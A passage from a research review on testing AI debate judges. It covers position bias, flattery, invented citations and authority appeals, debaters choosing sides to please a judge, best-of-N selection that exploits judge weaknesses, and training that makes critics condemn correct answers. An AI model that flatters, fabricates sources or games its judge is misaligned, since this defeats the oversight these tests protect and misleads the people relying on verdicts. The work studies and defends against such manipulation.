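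Averaging the votes is usually better. Suppose the judge reads a debate four times in each order. If the true side wins all four votes when it speaks first and two when it speaks second, it gets six of eight votes and a reward of 0.75. When Lukassen and colleagues averaged the typed decision models' probabilities over both orders, the position bias cancelled out and accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +3.8 points, but this took twice the computation.

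If the judge votes for whoever speaks first in a debate, averaging its verdicts over both speaking orders gives each side half the reward, and that debate provides no training signal. This may be why Kenton and colleagues found no significant gain in average accuracy from using both orders in their 2024 debates. They had already randomised which side came first, so any order effect would have largely cancelled out of the average anyway. Their result therefore doesn't show that the judges ignored order.

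### When the last speaker has seen more

When debaters speak simultaneously, neither has seen the other's speech from the same round, so the evaluator can swap the two speeches within each round without putting a reply before the claim it answers. Any change in the verdict beyond chance then comes from the judge.

In a sequential debate, the second speaker has read the first speaker's latest speech and may quote it. If the evaluator swaps the speeches, rebuttals appear before the claims they rebut, and the judge may react to the confusion. The only sound way to reverse the order is to generate a new debate with the other side opening. The second speaker still sees more of the opponent's case and gives a closing speech that nobody answers, so the result combines these real advantages with the judge's own preference for a speaking position. New speeches also vary by chance, so the evaluator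 needs several debates per question.

The evaluator can separate these causes by running debates in both formats. Suppose a side gains 3 points from appearing second on the page in simultaneous debates, and 12 points from speaking second in sequential ones. If the judge's preference for a position is the same in both formats, the other 9 points come from seeing more of the opponent's argument and having the last word. If making only the final round simultaneous then cuts the advantage from 12 points to 5, most of it came from speaking second in that round.

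The real advantages of speaking second probably explain some early findings about AI judges. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, GPT-3.5 favoured the side that concluded the debate. *Debatrix* (2024) had GPT-4 judge competitive debates between four teams, and GPT-4 always chose one of the two teams that spoke in the second half, usually the last one. The suggested reason is that the last team can refute the others without being refuted. A judge can reasonably find an unanswered rebuttal convincing, since it may be a good argument.

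Speaking last is also an advantage in Kovařík and Carey's mathematical model, although its error-free judge has no position bias. Suppose the judge's estimate of some quantity ends at 0.7 when the debater who wants it high speaks last, and at 0.4 when the debater who wants it low speaks last. Whatever the true value is, at least one of these estimates must be wrong by 0.15 or more, half the gap between them. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest, as a rule of thumb, that if reversing the order makes a large difference, the debate is probably far from promoting the truth. Randomising the order would make the contest fair but would not remove the error in each debate.

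Many designers avoid the problem by using simultaneous turns. Carro and colleagues did so because earlier work had found that sequential debate can favour the second speaker (see the next section). Human judges may instead favour the first speaker, as they seemed to in Liu and colleagues' detective debates. With simultaneous turns, however, a debater can't answer a claim until the next round. Khan and colleagues used three rounds so that debaters could criticise each other in the second and defend themselves in the third, but neither side could answer claims the other made in the final round.

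Simultaneous turns don't suit a debate between a proposer and a critic, because the critic needs to see the answer before attacking it. If the critic then speaks last, any advantage from speaking last makes the judge reject more correct answers, just as an attack by the critic would. The evaluator can test for this advantage by comparing debates where the proposer replies to the critic with debates where neutral text of the same length replaces the reply. If the judge rejects far fewer correct answers when it reads the reply, the critic was benefiting from the last word. The evaluator should also track how often the judge accepts wrong answers, since the reply gives a dishonest proposer the last word.

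### Judges that debate before voting

In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges can correct one another's biases by discussing the verdict. One model judged a pair of answers, and another, encouraged to disagree, criticised its verdict. The judge could then revise its decision, and the exchange ran for three rounds. Ma and colleagues measured consistency, the share of verdicts that stayed the same after they swapped the order of the answers or padded one of them.

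Consistency fell in the first round for every pair of models and mostly stayed low. When DeepSeek-V3 played both roles, its consistency after a swap dropped from 82% to 72% on one benchmark, and its consistency after padding dropped from 75% to 69%. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate among judges amplifies their biases.

The evidence that discussion made the judges lean further toward one position or toward longer answers is weaker than it looks, because the experiment did not subtract the verdicts that would have changed on a plain repetition. Each verdict now depended on several generated messages, including those of a critic prompted to disagree, so more verdicts would probably have changed even with identical inputs. The experiment shows that discussion made verdicts less stable, but showing a stronger lean would require measuring how many more verdicts changed than repetition alone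 would change.

Collecting verdicts separately worked better. In one version, GPT-4o-mini read four models' independent verdicts before giving its own. Compared with judging alone, its consistency after the order was swapped rose from 79% to 85% on one dataset, though its consistency after padding fell from 79% to 77%. A panel of judges should therefore probably vote before seeing each other's reasons, and the whole panel should then be tested for order and padding as a single judge would be.

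## Testing flattery, appeals to authority and emphatic language

Padding adds no information, so any effect it has on the verdict is a fault in the judge. Flattery, appeals to authority and a confident tone are harder to test because similar words can convey real evidence. A debater who cites a textbook may be pointing the judge to a good source, or may have made the book up. It helps to test three tactics separately, though they often appear in the same sentence: praising the judge, telling the judge what it already believes, and borrowing credibility from experts, citations, jargon or a confident tone.

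### Changing only the appeal

Praise is almost never evidence, but a compliment can contain evidence. When the judge asks a question, for example, a debater may answer that the judge has spotted the weakest step in the opponent's proof. If that is true, the judge should look at the step, but it would learn just as much if the debater named the step without the compliment. The evaluator therefore names the weakest step in both versions of the speech, then adds the compliment to one and a neutral remark of the same length to the other.

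Debaters can often explain a point well by starting from something the judge already believes. Suppose the question is whether a lower speed limit reduced accidents in a town, and the judge distrusts police statistics. A debater who cites hospital records offers evidence this judge can accept, but one who merely agrees that police statistics are worthless and then repeats its conclusion gives no reason to believe it. To test the effect of this kind of agreement, the evaluator asks the judge for its opinions before the debate and picks one unrelated to the question. The evaluator then uses three versions of the speech that differ in only one sentence, which agrees with that opinion, disagrees with it or mentions something neutral.

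A citation is legitimate evidence if the source exists, supports the claim and is more reliable than the judge's own reasoning. The evaluator can test the same argument with a real citation, an invented one in the same format, and a neutral remark in place of a citation. Suppose a side wins 50% of debates with the neutral remark, 58% with the invented citation and 59% with the real one. The appearance of a source then accounts for eight of the nine points gained. A judge that looks sources up should favor the real citation and penalize the invented one. The evaluator can also try a real source that doesn't support the claim, in case the judge checks only that the source exists.

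To test the effect of a confident tone, the evaluator keeps every claim and changes only how certain it sounds. A confident tone is evidence if the debater is right more often when it sounds more certain, which the evaluator can check against ground truth. But debaters rewarded for winning have a reason to sound certain even when they are wrong, and critics have become more emphatic in training (see the section on training). To test the effect of jargon, which Liu and colleagues tested on human judges, the evaluator needs a version that makes the same points in ordinary words.

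### What tests on AI graders have found

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested several of these appeals in an early study, *Justice or Prejudice?*. They had six AI judges compare pairs of answers before and after adding an invented citation to one answer. They also repeated the comparisons unchanged to measure how often verdicts changed anyway. ChatGPT changed 34% of its verdicts after the invented citation and 9% on plain repetition, an excess of about 24 points. The excess was 5 points for Claude 3.5 and only 1 for GPT-4-Turbo. Invented books and quotations swayed the judges more than invented web addresses did.

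Four of the six judges were more vulnerable to claims about majority opinion. Claude 3.5, which had resisted invented citations fairly well, was the most vulnerable to these claims, with an excess of about 30 points. However, Ye and colleagues put the claims in the judge's own instructions, where a debater cannot write.

Rewriting an answer in an emotional tone changed 20% to 35% of verdicts, while repeating the judgment without the rewrite changed at most 3%. The judges tended to turn against the emotional answer, so a debater who pleads or sounds alarmed may lose votes. A confident tone differs from an emotional one and needs a separate test.

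A year later, Hwang, Lee and colleagues tested flattery directly in *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025). They added a short appeal to each wrong solution to a set of mathematics problems and had 14 AI models score the results from 0 to 5. Their averages for each technique include only the cases where the score rose, so every technique looks effective. For the four judges with the most detailed results, the table below averages the percentage change in score over all six sets of problems, including those where the score fell. The appeal to consistency tells the judge that it has approved similar reasoning before.

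| Judge | Flattery | Expert approval | Majority opinion | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +0.5% | +4.6% | +0.6% | +4.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +1.1% | +1.4% | +1.4% | +2.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +0.9% | +0.9% | −0.4% | +4.0% |
| GPT-4o | −1.1% | −1.0% | −4.5% | +1.7% |

Flattery had little effect on any of these judges, and GPT-4o marked it down slightly. The appeal to consistency worked better. Of the four, it comes closest to telling the judge what it already believes. The appeal is made up, but the judge has no memory of earlier grading and so cannot check it.

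The smallest score changes may not be due to the persuasive language, since Hwang and colleagues did not test a neutral remark of the same length. They also used only wrong solutions, so a lower score always counts as resistance to persuasion. If GPT-4o also gives correct solutions lower scores when they include such language, an honest debater could lose for mentioning that most experts agree.

Small changes in score can still matter when two answers are close. When Qwen 2.5 14B compared pairs of wrong solutions, adding an expert's approval to one solution raised its wins from 36% to 41%. The other solution's wins fell by only one percentage point, so most of the gain came from ties.

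Expert approval can have a far larger effect on a model that answers questions itself. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) added one line to multiple-choice questions, stating without reasons that a person of a given rank thought a certain answer was right. They varied the person's rank and whether the endorsed answer was correct. On medical questions, a small DeepSeek model scored 54.3% without any endorsement. Its accuracy fell by 1.9 points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer, and by 35.6 points when a board-certified physician did. It rose by 38.1 points when the physician endorsed the right answer.

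It makes sense for a model that gets almost half the questions wrong to defer to a real physician. In a debate, however, either side can invent one. The gain and loss are nearly equal, which suggests that an invented physician would help the false side about as much as the true one.

Credentials seem to add less when an argument comes with them. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, challenged nine models after they had given a verdict on matters such as whether a text was harmful. A counterargument alone changed 19.4% of yes-or-no verdicts at the first attempt. Attributing the challenge to an expert raised the figure only to 21.5%. On a five-point scale, the figures were 5.8% and 6.2%. A judge may rely on credentials mainly when it has no argument to assess, but model size could also explain the difference, because the models in Mammen and colleagues' study were much smaller.

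A claim that three independent reviewers disagreed changed more verdicts, 32.3% on yes-or-no questions and 22.0% on the five-point scale. The message contained three arguments instead of one, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of majority opinion. A matched version would attribute all three arguments to a single reviewer.

In *Jagged Judges*, GPT-5 changed 32% of its verdicts at the first attempt, averaged over the four kinds of scripted challenge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 26%, compared with 9% for Grok-4.1 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Trivial changes such as rereading or reordering changed only 2% to 9% of verdicts across all nine models, so a judge that gives the same verdict on every rereading may still change it when somebody objects. The study deliberately used borderline cases. On a random sample from one of its datasets, 12.4% of verdicts changed after ten turns of appeals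 to expert authority, compared with 20.3% on the borderline cases.

Between 56% and 63% of the verdict changes under scripted pressure moved away from the correct answer. A judge that was right 60% of the time and changed verdicts at random would produce a similar figure, so this does not show that pressure favours falsehood. The result is consistent with pressure working equally well against correct and incorrect verdicts.

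### When an opponent can answer

These tests inserted the appeals by script, and none had a second debater to reply. *Belief in Authority* (2026) argues that inserted authority cues are unrealistic and miss the patterns that emerge when models write freely. Comparing matched versions is still the best way to find out what caused a change in the verdict, but the evaluator should also count the appeals that debaters make unprompted.

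In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested free-form advocacy, which is closer to debate. AI advocates argued both sides of 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, and 20 AI judge set-ups decided the winner. Depending on the judge, the best advocate beat the weakest in 63% to 90% of cases, although each argued both sides equally often on average.

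Suttle and Lillis tested how much of this came from legal content by giving an advocate a summary of the arguments that lawyers had used in the real case and having it argue against the same model without the summary. The informed advocate won more often in all eight trials, but by small margins. Giving every advocate the arguments also did little to narrow the gap between strong and weak ones. The rest of the gap may come from style, but it could also come from clearer reasoning about the same points, which a judge should reward.

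Suttle and Lillis also found a form of deference that may be specific to conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5, without extended reasoning, reversed its decision in 29% of trials when it read the case with an argument for the other side. When it saw its own earlier decision, followed by a user making that same argument, it reversed in 88%. They think opposing advocates largely neutralise this tendency because the judge has no single user to agree with. That is plausible, but they never showed the judge its own earlier decision in their two-sided trials. The problem could return if the judge has to give a provisional verdict between debate rounds.

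### Debaters who choose a side to suit the judge

A debater who knows what the judge believes can do more than compliment the judge. In one of the few direct tests, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four models for their opinions on 300 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They kept the 145 on which every model gave the same opinion after rewording. Before each sequential debate, they told one model that the judge was a person likely to hold the opposite opinion, and asked which side the model wanted to argue.

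When the models read a description of the judge, they tended to choose the judge's side over their own. Without one, they rarely abandoned their own opinion, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o switched more often when they expected an opponent, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where there is no opponent. The description was false. The real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, never received it and was told to be objective.

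Carro and colleagues then compared sequential and simultaneous debates. Each pairing of models produced 290 sequential debates, of which the second speaker would usually win between 128 and 162 by chance alone. In every pairing except o3 against Gemini, the second speaker won significantly more often than expected by chance. The researchers attribute this to a bias toward the second speaker.

The way sides were assigned is another possible cause. The first speaker had chosen its side, often to please a judge who did not exist, and the second speaker had to take the other. The real judge strongly favored particular answers. Over repeated sequential debates on the same question, it chose the same answer 85.9% of the time on average, whoever was arguing. If the judge shared the debaters' original opinions, the first speaker was often arguing for the side the judge disliked. To separate the effect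 of speaking order from the effect of side, the experiment would have needed to fix the sides and alternate who spoke first.

In simultaneous debates, where each model argued both sides, o3 was the most persuasive, with an Elo rating of 110.7, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 (12.9), GPT-4o (−35.3) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (−88.3). All four did better when defending their own opinions. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the same pattern would appear if the judge shared the debaters' opinions, because a model defending its own opinion would also be arguing for the side the judge already favoured.

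GPT-5-chat compared 1,740 pairs of arguments written by models, without knowing which argument in each pair matched the writer's own opinion. It rated the arguments against the writer's opinion as more relevant, clearer and better supported significantly more often than not. It also found them slightly more aggressive, picking them as the less aggressive of the pair 46.4% of the time. Judging persuasiveness by these ratings would have led to the opposite conclusion from the verdicts, so it is risky to treat an AI model's rating of argument quality as proof that a debater won fairly.

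### Judges with different beliefs

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease, with GPT-4o as debater or consultant. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Judges with mainstream views finished 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Sceptics finished 4.7 points more accurate after debate, but that difference could be due to chance.

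In the consultancies, when the consultant argued for a mistake the judge had already made, the judge ended up with the right answer in only 18.9% of sessions, compared with 74.7% when the consultant argued against the mistake. Agreement did this damage without flattery, because these judges heard no objection to what they already thought. In a debate, an opponent supplies that objection.

Rahman and colleagues had two AI models label the persuasion strategies in the transcripts. Debaters presented conflicting evidence in 67% of claims with both sceptical and mainstream judges. They encouraged critical thinking in 25% of claims with sceptical judges and 28% with mainstream ones, and offered alternative explanations in 23% and 27%. They rarely tried to build rapport, appeal to empathy or tell stories. This is weak evidence that debaters avoid flattery, because they had sources to cite and did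 not know the human judges' beliefs, which made it hard to tailor appeals to them.

To test the effect of debaters knowing about the judge, the researchers gave GPT-4o judges personas that matched the human participants. The judges were right in 78.5% of debates when the debaters saw the persona and 77.3% when they did not. Chance could easily explain this difference if each figure comes from about 448 debates, the number in the human study. Both debaters saw the persona, so the effects of any flattery could also have cancelled out in the average.

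### Telling flattery apart from a better explanation

A debater that changes its speech after reading about the judge may be explaining its argument more clearly. For example, a judge who knows no statistics needs a different account of a drug trial from one who teaches the subject. A test that only counts tailored speeches would therefore misclassify some clear explanations as manipulation.

One way to separate flattery from better explanation is to show the judge's profile to one debater at a time. Suppose the judge is right in 70% of debates when neither side sees the profile, 80% when only the true side sees it, and 68% when only the false side sees it. The profile then helps the true side by 10 points and the false side by 2. Flattery should help both sides equally, so it probably accounts for about 2 points of the true side's gain, and better explanation for the other 8. If each side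 had gained 6 points, the profile would have helped debaters win without helping the judge find the right answer.

The evaluator can then give the debater a false profile that describes a judge with the opposite opinions. If the debater gains as much from the false profile as from the true one, the gain comes from thinking about an audience at all, not from matching this judge. The evaluator can also compare the speeches written for the two profiles to see what the debater is willing to change. An honest debater might use new examples, simpler words or a different order of points. If the debater asserts a fact to one judge and denies it to the other, it is telling each judge what that judge wants to hear. For this comparison, the debater must argue the same side both times, whereas Carro and colleagues let their debaters choose a side.

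Splitting the judge's profile into two versions also helps. One lists only what the judge knows, which a debater can use to explain better. The other lists only opinions unrelated to the question, such as the judge's taste in music during a debate about a drug trial. If a debater wins more often with this second version, it can only have done so by pleasing the judge.

Hiding the judge's profile works only if the debater can't learn about the judge in other ways. In interactive debates, the judge's questions can reveal its opinions, so the evaluator should fix the questions in advance or leave them out of this test. A debater trained on the judge's verdicts may know that judge's preferences without a profile, so the evaluator should test it with a judge it hasn't encountered.

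## Selecting the arguments that win: best-of-N tests

A judge may resist every compliment, invented citation and embedded instruction in a scripted test and still favour a phrase that nobody suspected would matter. If debaters sometimes use that phrase by chance, it will appear more often in the arguments the judge picks as winners, which exposes the bias.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case outside debate in which an automated optimiser repeatedly revised an AI system to raise its score from an AI judge. The optimiser had not been told that the judge was sensitive to certain keywords, but mimicking the right wording was an easier way to raise the score than being more precise, and the score rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. *Turning Bias into Bugs* likewise found that a search over writing styles, guided by the judge's scores, can mislead AI judges without changing an answer's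 meaning.

A best-of-N test puts this kind of pressure on debaters without training them. The evaluator draws N responses from the same debater, has the judge score each one, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The evaluator then checks the winning answers against ground truth.

### How selection amplifies an attack

Suppose 5% of a debater's speeches contain an attack that always wins, and every other speech wins less often. Best-of-N picks an attack whenever at least one of the N speeches contains it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95^N. That is 40% for best-of-10 and 64% for best-of-20. The table gives the same calculation for rarer attacks.

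| Share of speeches with the attack | Best-of-10 | Best-of-20 | Best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |

Good arguments can lower these figures. Suppose another 15% of speeches contain honest arguments that score as high as the attack, and the evaluator breaks ties at random. Best-of-10 then picks one of the top-scoring speeches 89% of the time, but only a quarter of those are attacks, so it picks an attack 22% of the time. This figure can't exceed 25%, however large N becomes.

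The evaluator doesn't have to draw new speeches for each value of N. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derived the exact chance that best-of-N selects a given response. Take a pool of S responses with different scores, ranked from 1 for the lowest to S for the highest. If the evaluator draws N times from the pool, putting each response back, the chance of selecting the response with rank r is:

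(r/S)^N − ((r − 1)/S)^N

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below r. In a pool of 50, best-of-10 selects the top response 18% of the time, the second 15% and the 25th 0.05%. The accuracy after selection is the sum of these chances for all the correct responses, so one pool is enough to calculate it at many levels of optimisation pressure.

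A rising win rate doesn't by itself show that the answers are improving. Beirami and colleagues also show that a best-of-N response outscores an ordinary response from the same model at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 91% for best-of-10. A judge that scored responses at random would reach this ceiling too, because an ordinary response would have only a one in eleven chance of beating the other ten. The evaluator therefore has to plot accuracy alongside the win rate. If both rise, the selected answers are getting better. If the win rate rises while accuracy falls, selection is exploiting weaknesses in the judge.

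### Selecting against a judge alone

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran such a test without a critic on 120 programming problems. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 programs for each problem and also judged them, while hidden tests showed which programs worked. Without selection, the judge accepted about 47% of programs and 27% worked. Among the programs chosen by best-of-16 selection, it accepted about 88%, but only 29% worked. The gap between the share accepted and the share that worked grew from 20 percentage points to 59.

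Other judges then evaluated the same programs. The larger Qwen3-8B still had a gap of 38 points after selection. With a strict prompt, Llama 3.1 8B accepted fewer of the selected programs than actually worked, by 11 points, and with a lenient prompt it accepted 72 points too many. A best-of-N result therefore applies only to the judge and prompt tested, as do results for embedded instructions.

The choice of questions also limits what the test can measure. As Zhou points out, the gap can't exceed the share of selected answers that are wrong, since a judge can do no worse than accept them all. If 90% of the selected answers are right, the gap can be at most 10 points, however easy the judge is to fool. A pool with no wrong answers can't be used to check whether the judge accepts them, and even a perfect judge can't select a right answer from a pool that has none. An evaluator should therefore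 use questions that the debater sometimes gets right and often gets wrong, and report how many pools contain both right and wrong answers.

### A tree of solutions, critiques and rebuttals

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment extended best-of-N to both sides of a debate. Khan and colleagues had earlier used it with a placeholder for one player's turn. The newer study used debates between a proposer and a critic, and in some versions the proposer replied to the critique.

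For each question, the main debater model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. These form a tree with 50,000 complete debates. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each debate by answering yes or no to whether the solution was correct. The proposer's score was the probability the judge gave to "yes", divided by the total probability it gave to "yes" and "no". Each tree took about 52,500 calls to the debater model and cost roughly $500, plus $3 for judging.

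The selection starts at the ends of the tree and works back. Without rebuttals, each solution has 50 scores, one for each critique. The researchers apply the ranking formula to these critiques in reverse order, because lower scores are better for the critic. The weighted average is the solution's value against a critic of that strength. They then apply the formula to the solutions, using these values as scores, and calculate how often the selected solution is correct. Rebuttals add another layer to the tree. Each player can have a different N, so the researchers can increase the selection pressure on one player at a time.

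This invented example has two solutions with three critiques each:

| Solution | Judge's scores after each critique | Value against an ordinary critic | Value against a best-of-2 critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The proposer does better with A against an ordinary critic and with B against a best-of-2 critic. Selecting the critic improves the outcome if the critique that brings A down to 0.2 identifies a real error. If A is correct and the critique is an attack on the judge, selection favours the attack and penalises a correct answer.

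Arcadia Alignment used 28 questions in three domains: competitive programming, visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, and mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 had answered correctly in more than 5% but no more than 60% of attempts.

Selecting solutions against the judge alone generally raised the proposer's win rate by more than 20 points. In programming, accuracy fell as the win rate rose, and Arcadia Alignment also reports judge hacking on the Lean proofs. But accuracy rose by about 20 points on the visual puzzles. Selecting with a weak judge can evidently improve accuracy in one domain and reduce it in another, so a good result on puzzles doesn't replace a test on code.

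Adding a critic reduced judge hacking. In programming and on the proofs, it lowered the proposer's win rate and raised accuracy. A rebuttal raised accuracy in programming and on the puzzles, but on the proofs it lowered accuracy and raised the win rate. The pattern was similar for several other debaters and judges, and for 30 questions chosen at random from those that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly only some of the time.

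These gains could have come from the extra text in the critique and rebuttal. To check, the researchers ran the proposer without a critic and gave it a thinking budget as long as the longest critique and rebuttal together. Debate still did better on programming and the puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on the proofs.

### Why selecting the critic added nothing measurable

Adding a critic helped, but selecting the critic's strongest critiques made no measurable difference to accuracy in any domain. The test could have missed a small benefit from a stronger critic, because it used only 28 questions and the estimates get noisier as selection pressure increases and the result depends on fewer critiques. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that a selected critic may start to matter only under stronger pressure on the proposer, once an ordinary critic can no longer prevent judge hacking.

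A follow-up analysis found that much of the benefit of extra critiques comes from averaging. A solution's value against an "ordinary" critic is the judge's average score over 50 critiques, which is far steadier than its score after one. Picking the most damaging of these critiques added little, except in programming debates with a rebuttal. A live debate normally has a single critique, so the test may overstate how much one critic would help.

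The critics were also handicapped because the researchers had switched off the model's hidden reasoning to save money. Without it, a critic often claimed several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, and by then the judge had good reason to distrust it.

Selecting the critic did help on five of the ten programming questions, which Arcadia Alignment attributes to critics that computed a counterexample. One of its published transcripts complicates that explanation. The criticized program uses a guessed formula for the average number of random steps a walker needs to visit every point of a network. Both critiques test it on a line of three points, starting in the middle. The walker reaches one end in one step and then needs four more on average to reach the other, so the answer is 5, but the formula gives 6.

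The weaker critique miscalculated the answer as 6 and concluded that the formula was right in this case, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. The stronger critique miscalculated the answer as 4 and declared the program wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. That verdict was right, and the test case does expose the program's error, but the critique reached it through bad arithmetic. An equally confident mistake could have led the judge to reject a correct program. An evaluator should therefore check a sample of the selected critiques as well as the verdicts they produce.

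### Longer selection and judges that adapt

Selecting for persuasion does not always mislead the judge. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* started with 35 debating prompts in seven styles and ran tournaments for 20 generations. After each generation, it generally replaced the less successful half of the prompts in each style with variations on the winners. In a run with 10 questions, prompts with higher win ratings also led to more accurate verdicts, with a correlation of 0.89.

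That correlation is less reassuring than it seems, partly because it included a style that the researchers deliberately kept inept. A prompt that produces poor speeches will lose debates and also give the judge little information. The researchers also measured accuracy with the same prompt on both sides, so the effect of an attack that helped each side equally could have cancelled out. In a larger run, prompts based on rational argument led for most of the tournament, but prompts based on deception overtook them in the last two generations.

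An experiment from August 2026 varied the pressure more finely, using a new version of Irving and colleagues' pixel game. The judge, again an image classifier, saw 4 of an image's 36 cells. In consultancy, one agent named what the image showed and chose all four cells. In debate, an opponent chose two of the four. Each agent picked at random from its k best moves, so a smaller k put more pressure on the judge.

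The experimenters first used a fixed judge trained on randomly chosen cells. As the consultant became more selective, the accuracy of the answer it named fell by 3 to 23 percentage points across all six sets of images. On one altered set of handwritten digits, it fell from 95% to 72%, while debate with the strongest selection stayed at 93%. The opponent in debate mostly stopped the first agent from exploiting the judge, but debate did no better than averaging the judge's verdicts over every possible choice of cells, which also gave 95%.

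On five of the six sets, the judge's own accuracy in consultancy rose at first, as the consultant chose more informative cells, and began to fall only when the consultant was close to full strength. An evaluator who tested only up to moderate pressure would have missed the decline and concluded that selection was helping.

The experimenters then trained judges alongside the agents, updating each judge on the cells that the agents chose to show it. With these judges, no form of debate clearly beat consultancy. On the ordinary digits, debate and consultancy both reached about 94% when the judge could see the named answer. This suggests that debate helped the fixed judge largely by protecting it from attacks on weaknesses that training can remove. But these judges were tiny classifiers looking at pixels, and training them required the correct label for every image, which developers don't have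 for the questions where they want to use debate.

### What selection can miss

Best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely. A best-of-20 test will therefore almost never select an attack found in 0.01% of speeches, even if the attack always wins. Training can make an attack much more common because each update builds on the last. Suppose a developer repeatedly trains a debater to imitate its own best-of-10 speeches. If the imitation is perfect and the attack always wins, the attack's share grows from 0.01% to 0.1%, 1%, 10% and, after the fourth round, 63%. When Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer with no critic, impersonating the judge or a critic eventually became almost universal (see the next section).

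An evaluator can partly make up for this by adding speeches from debaters prompted to manipulate the judge. If one of those speeches wins, the judge has a weakness that a debater might find in training. The evaluator should report these results separately, because the mixed pool no longer reflects how often the original debater attacks.

Best-of-N also starts afresh on every question, so it doesn't favor a trick that sways the judge on any topic over a phrase that happens to work once. Training would reinforce the trick each time it won. To find such tricks, the evaluator can label the tactics in all the speeches and compare how often each appears before and after selection. If emphatic language appears in 10% of all critiques but 35% of the selected ones, and the increase recurs across unrelated questions, emphatic language is a good candidate for a matched test. The increase alone doesn't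 prove an attack, since critics may also be more emphatic when they have found a real error.

Judges that reason before deciding are harder to test this way. Arcadia Alignment's judge gave a one-word answer, and its probability for that word provided a finely graded score. A reasoning judge has to read each debate several times to produce a similar score. Eight readings allow only nine possible scores, so many responses will tie for first place, some of them by luck. The evaluator should have the judge read the selected responses again and use only the new verdicts to measure the win rate.

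Arcadia Alignment tried eight readings with a reasoning judge on the programming questions. The conclusions about critics and rebuttals held, but when it selected solutions against the judge alone, accuracy was higher than with the one-word judge. Tests with one-word judges may therefore exaggerate how easily a proposer can fool a reasoning judge when there is no critic.

The benefit of reasoning may depend on whether the judge can solve the problem. In Zhou's programming test, requiring Qwen3-8B to commit to its own solution before scoring cut the gap between approval and truth from 38 points to 23. For Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the same requirement widened the gap from 59 points to 64. The smaller model's result is more worrying for debate, because debate is meant for questions the judge can't solve by itself.

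## Training debaters against the judge

Unlike best-of-N selection, which leaves the debater unchanged, training adjusts the debater's weights after each batch of verdicts. Over many updates, this can make both good arguments and attacks on the judge far more common.

### An early success

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) provided the first clear evidence that training debaters to win could help the judge. Two copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B, read a short story and argued for assigned answers, one right and one wrong. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the speeches and the passages they quoted. The original judge agreed with a consultant arguing unopposed 72% of the time, even though consultants defended the wrong answer half the time. The researchers therefore first trained the judge on human verdicts from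 earlier studies, then kept it fixed.

At each turn, the debater in training wrote two alternative speeches. The researchers played out the debate after each one and used the judge's average final confidence in the debater's side as the reward, r. They then trained the debater to prefer one speech over the other with a probability that depended on the difference in reward:

P(prefer speech 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂)))

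If the judge's confidence averages 0.8 after speech 1 and 0.6 after speech 2, the target probability is 80%.

Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. On 433 new questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters than with the untrained ones. Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants. Their rate of convincing the judge rose from 36% to 50%, but the judge became no more accurate.

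The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before. The consultants mostly repeated themselves, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in the first. The researchers showed the speeches to another judge, GPT-4o. The debaters that won most often with the original judge also won most often with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The consultants had probably learned to exploit peculiarities of the original judge.

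This result is weak evidence on whether an opponent can stop an attack by exposing it. When the judge read speeches from two consultants who never saw each other's arguments, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% after debates. The judge seems to have benefited mostly from seeing evidence for both sides. The debaters were also much smaller than the judge, and their only advantage was access to the story, so stronger debaters could have found attacks that these missed.

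### A critic that learned to condemn correct answers

More recent experiments let a proposer write its own answer and train a critic to argue against it, so neither debater has to defend an assigned false answer. The researchers can also measure whether the proposer's answers improve.

In a small experiment from 2026, the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B played both proposer and critic on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. A much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the debates. In the short version, the critic replied once to the proposal. In the long version, the proposer then answered the critique and the critic spoke again. The experimenters also trained one proposer on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and another on whether its answers were correct.

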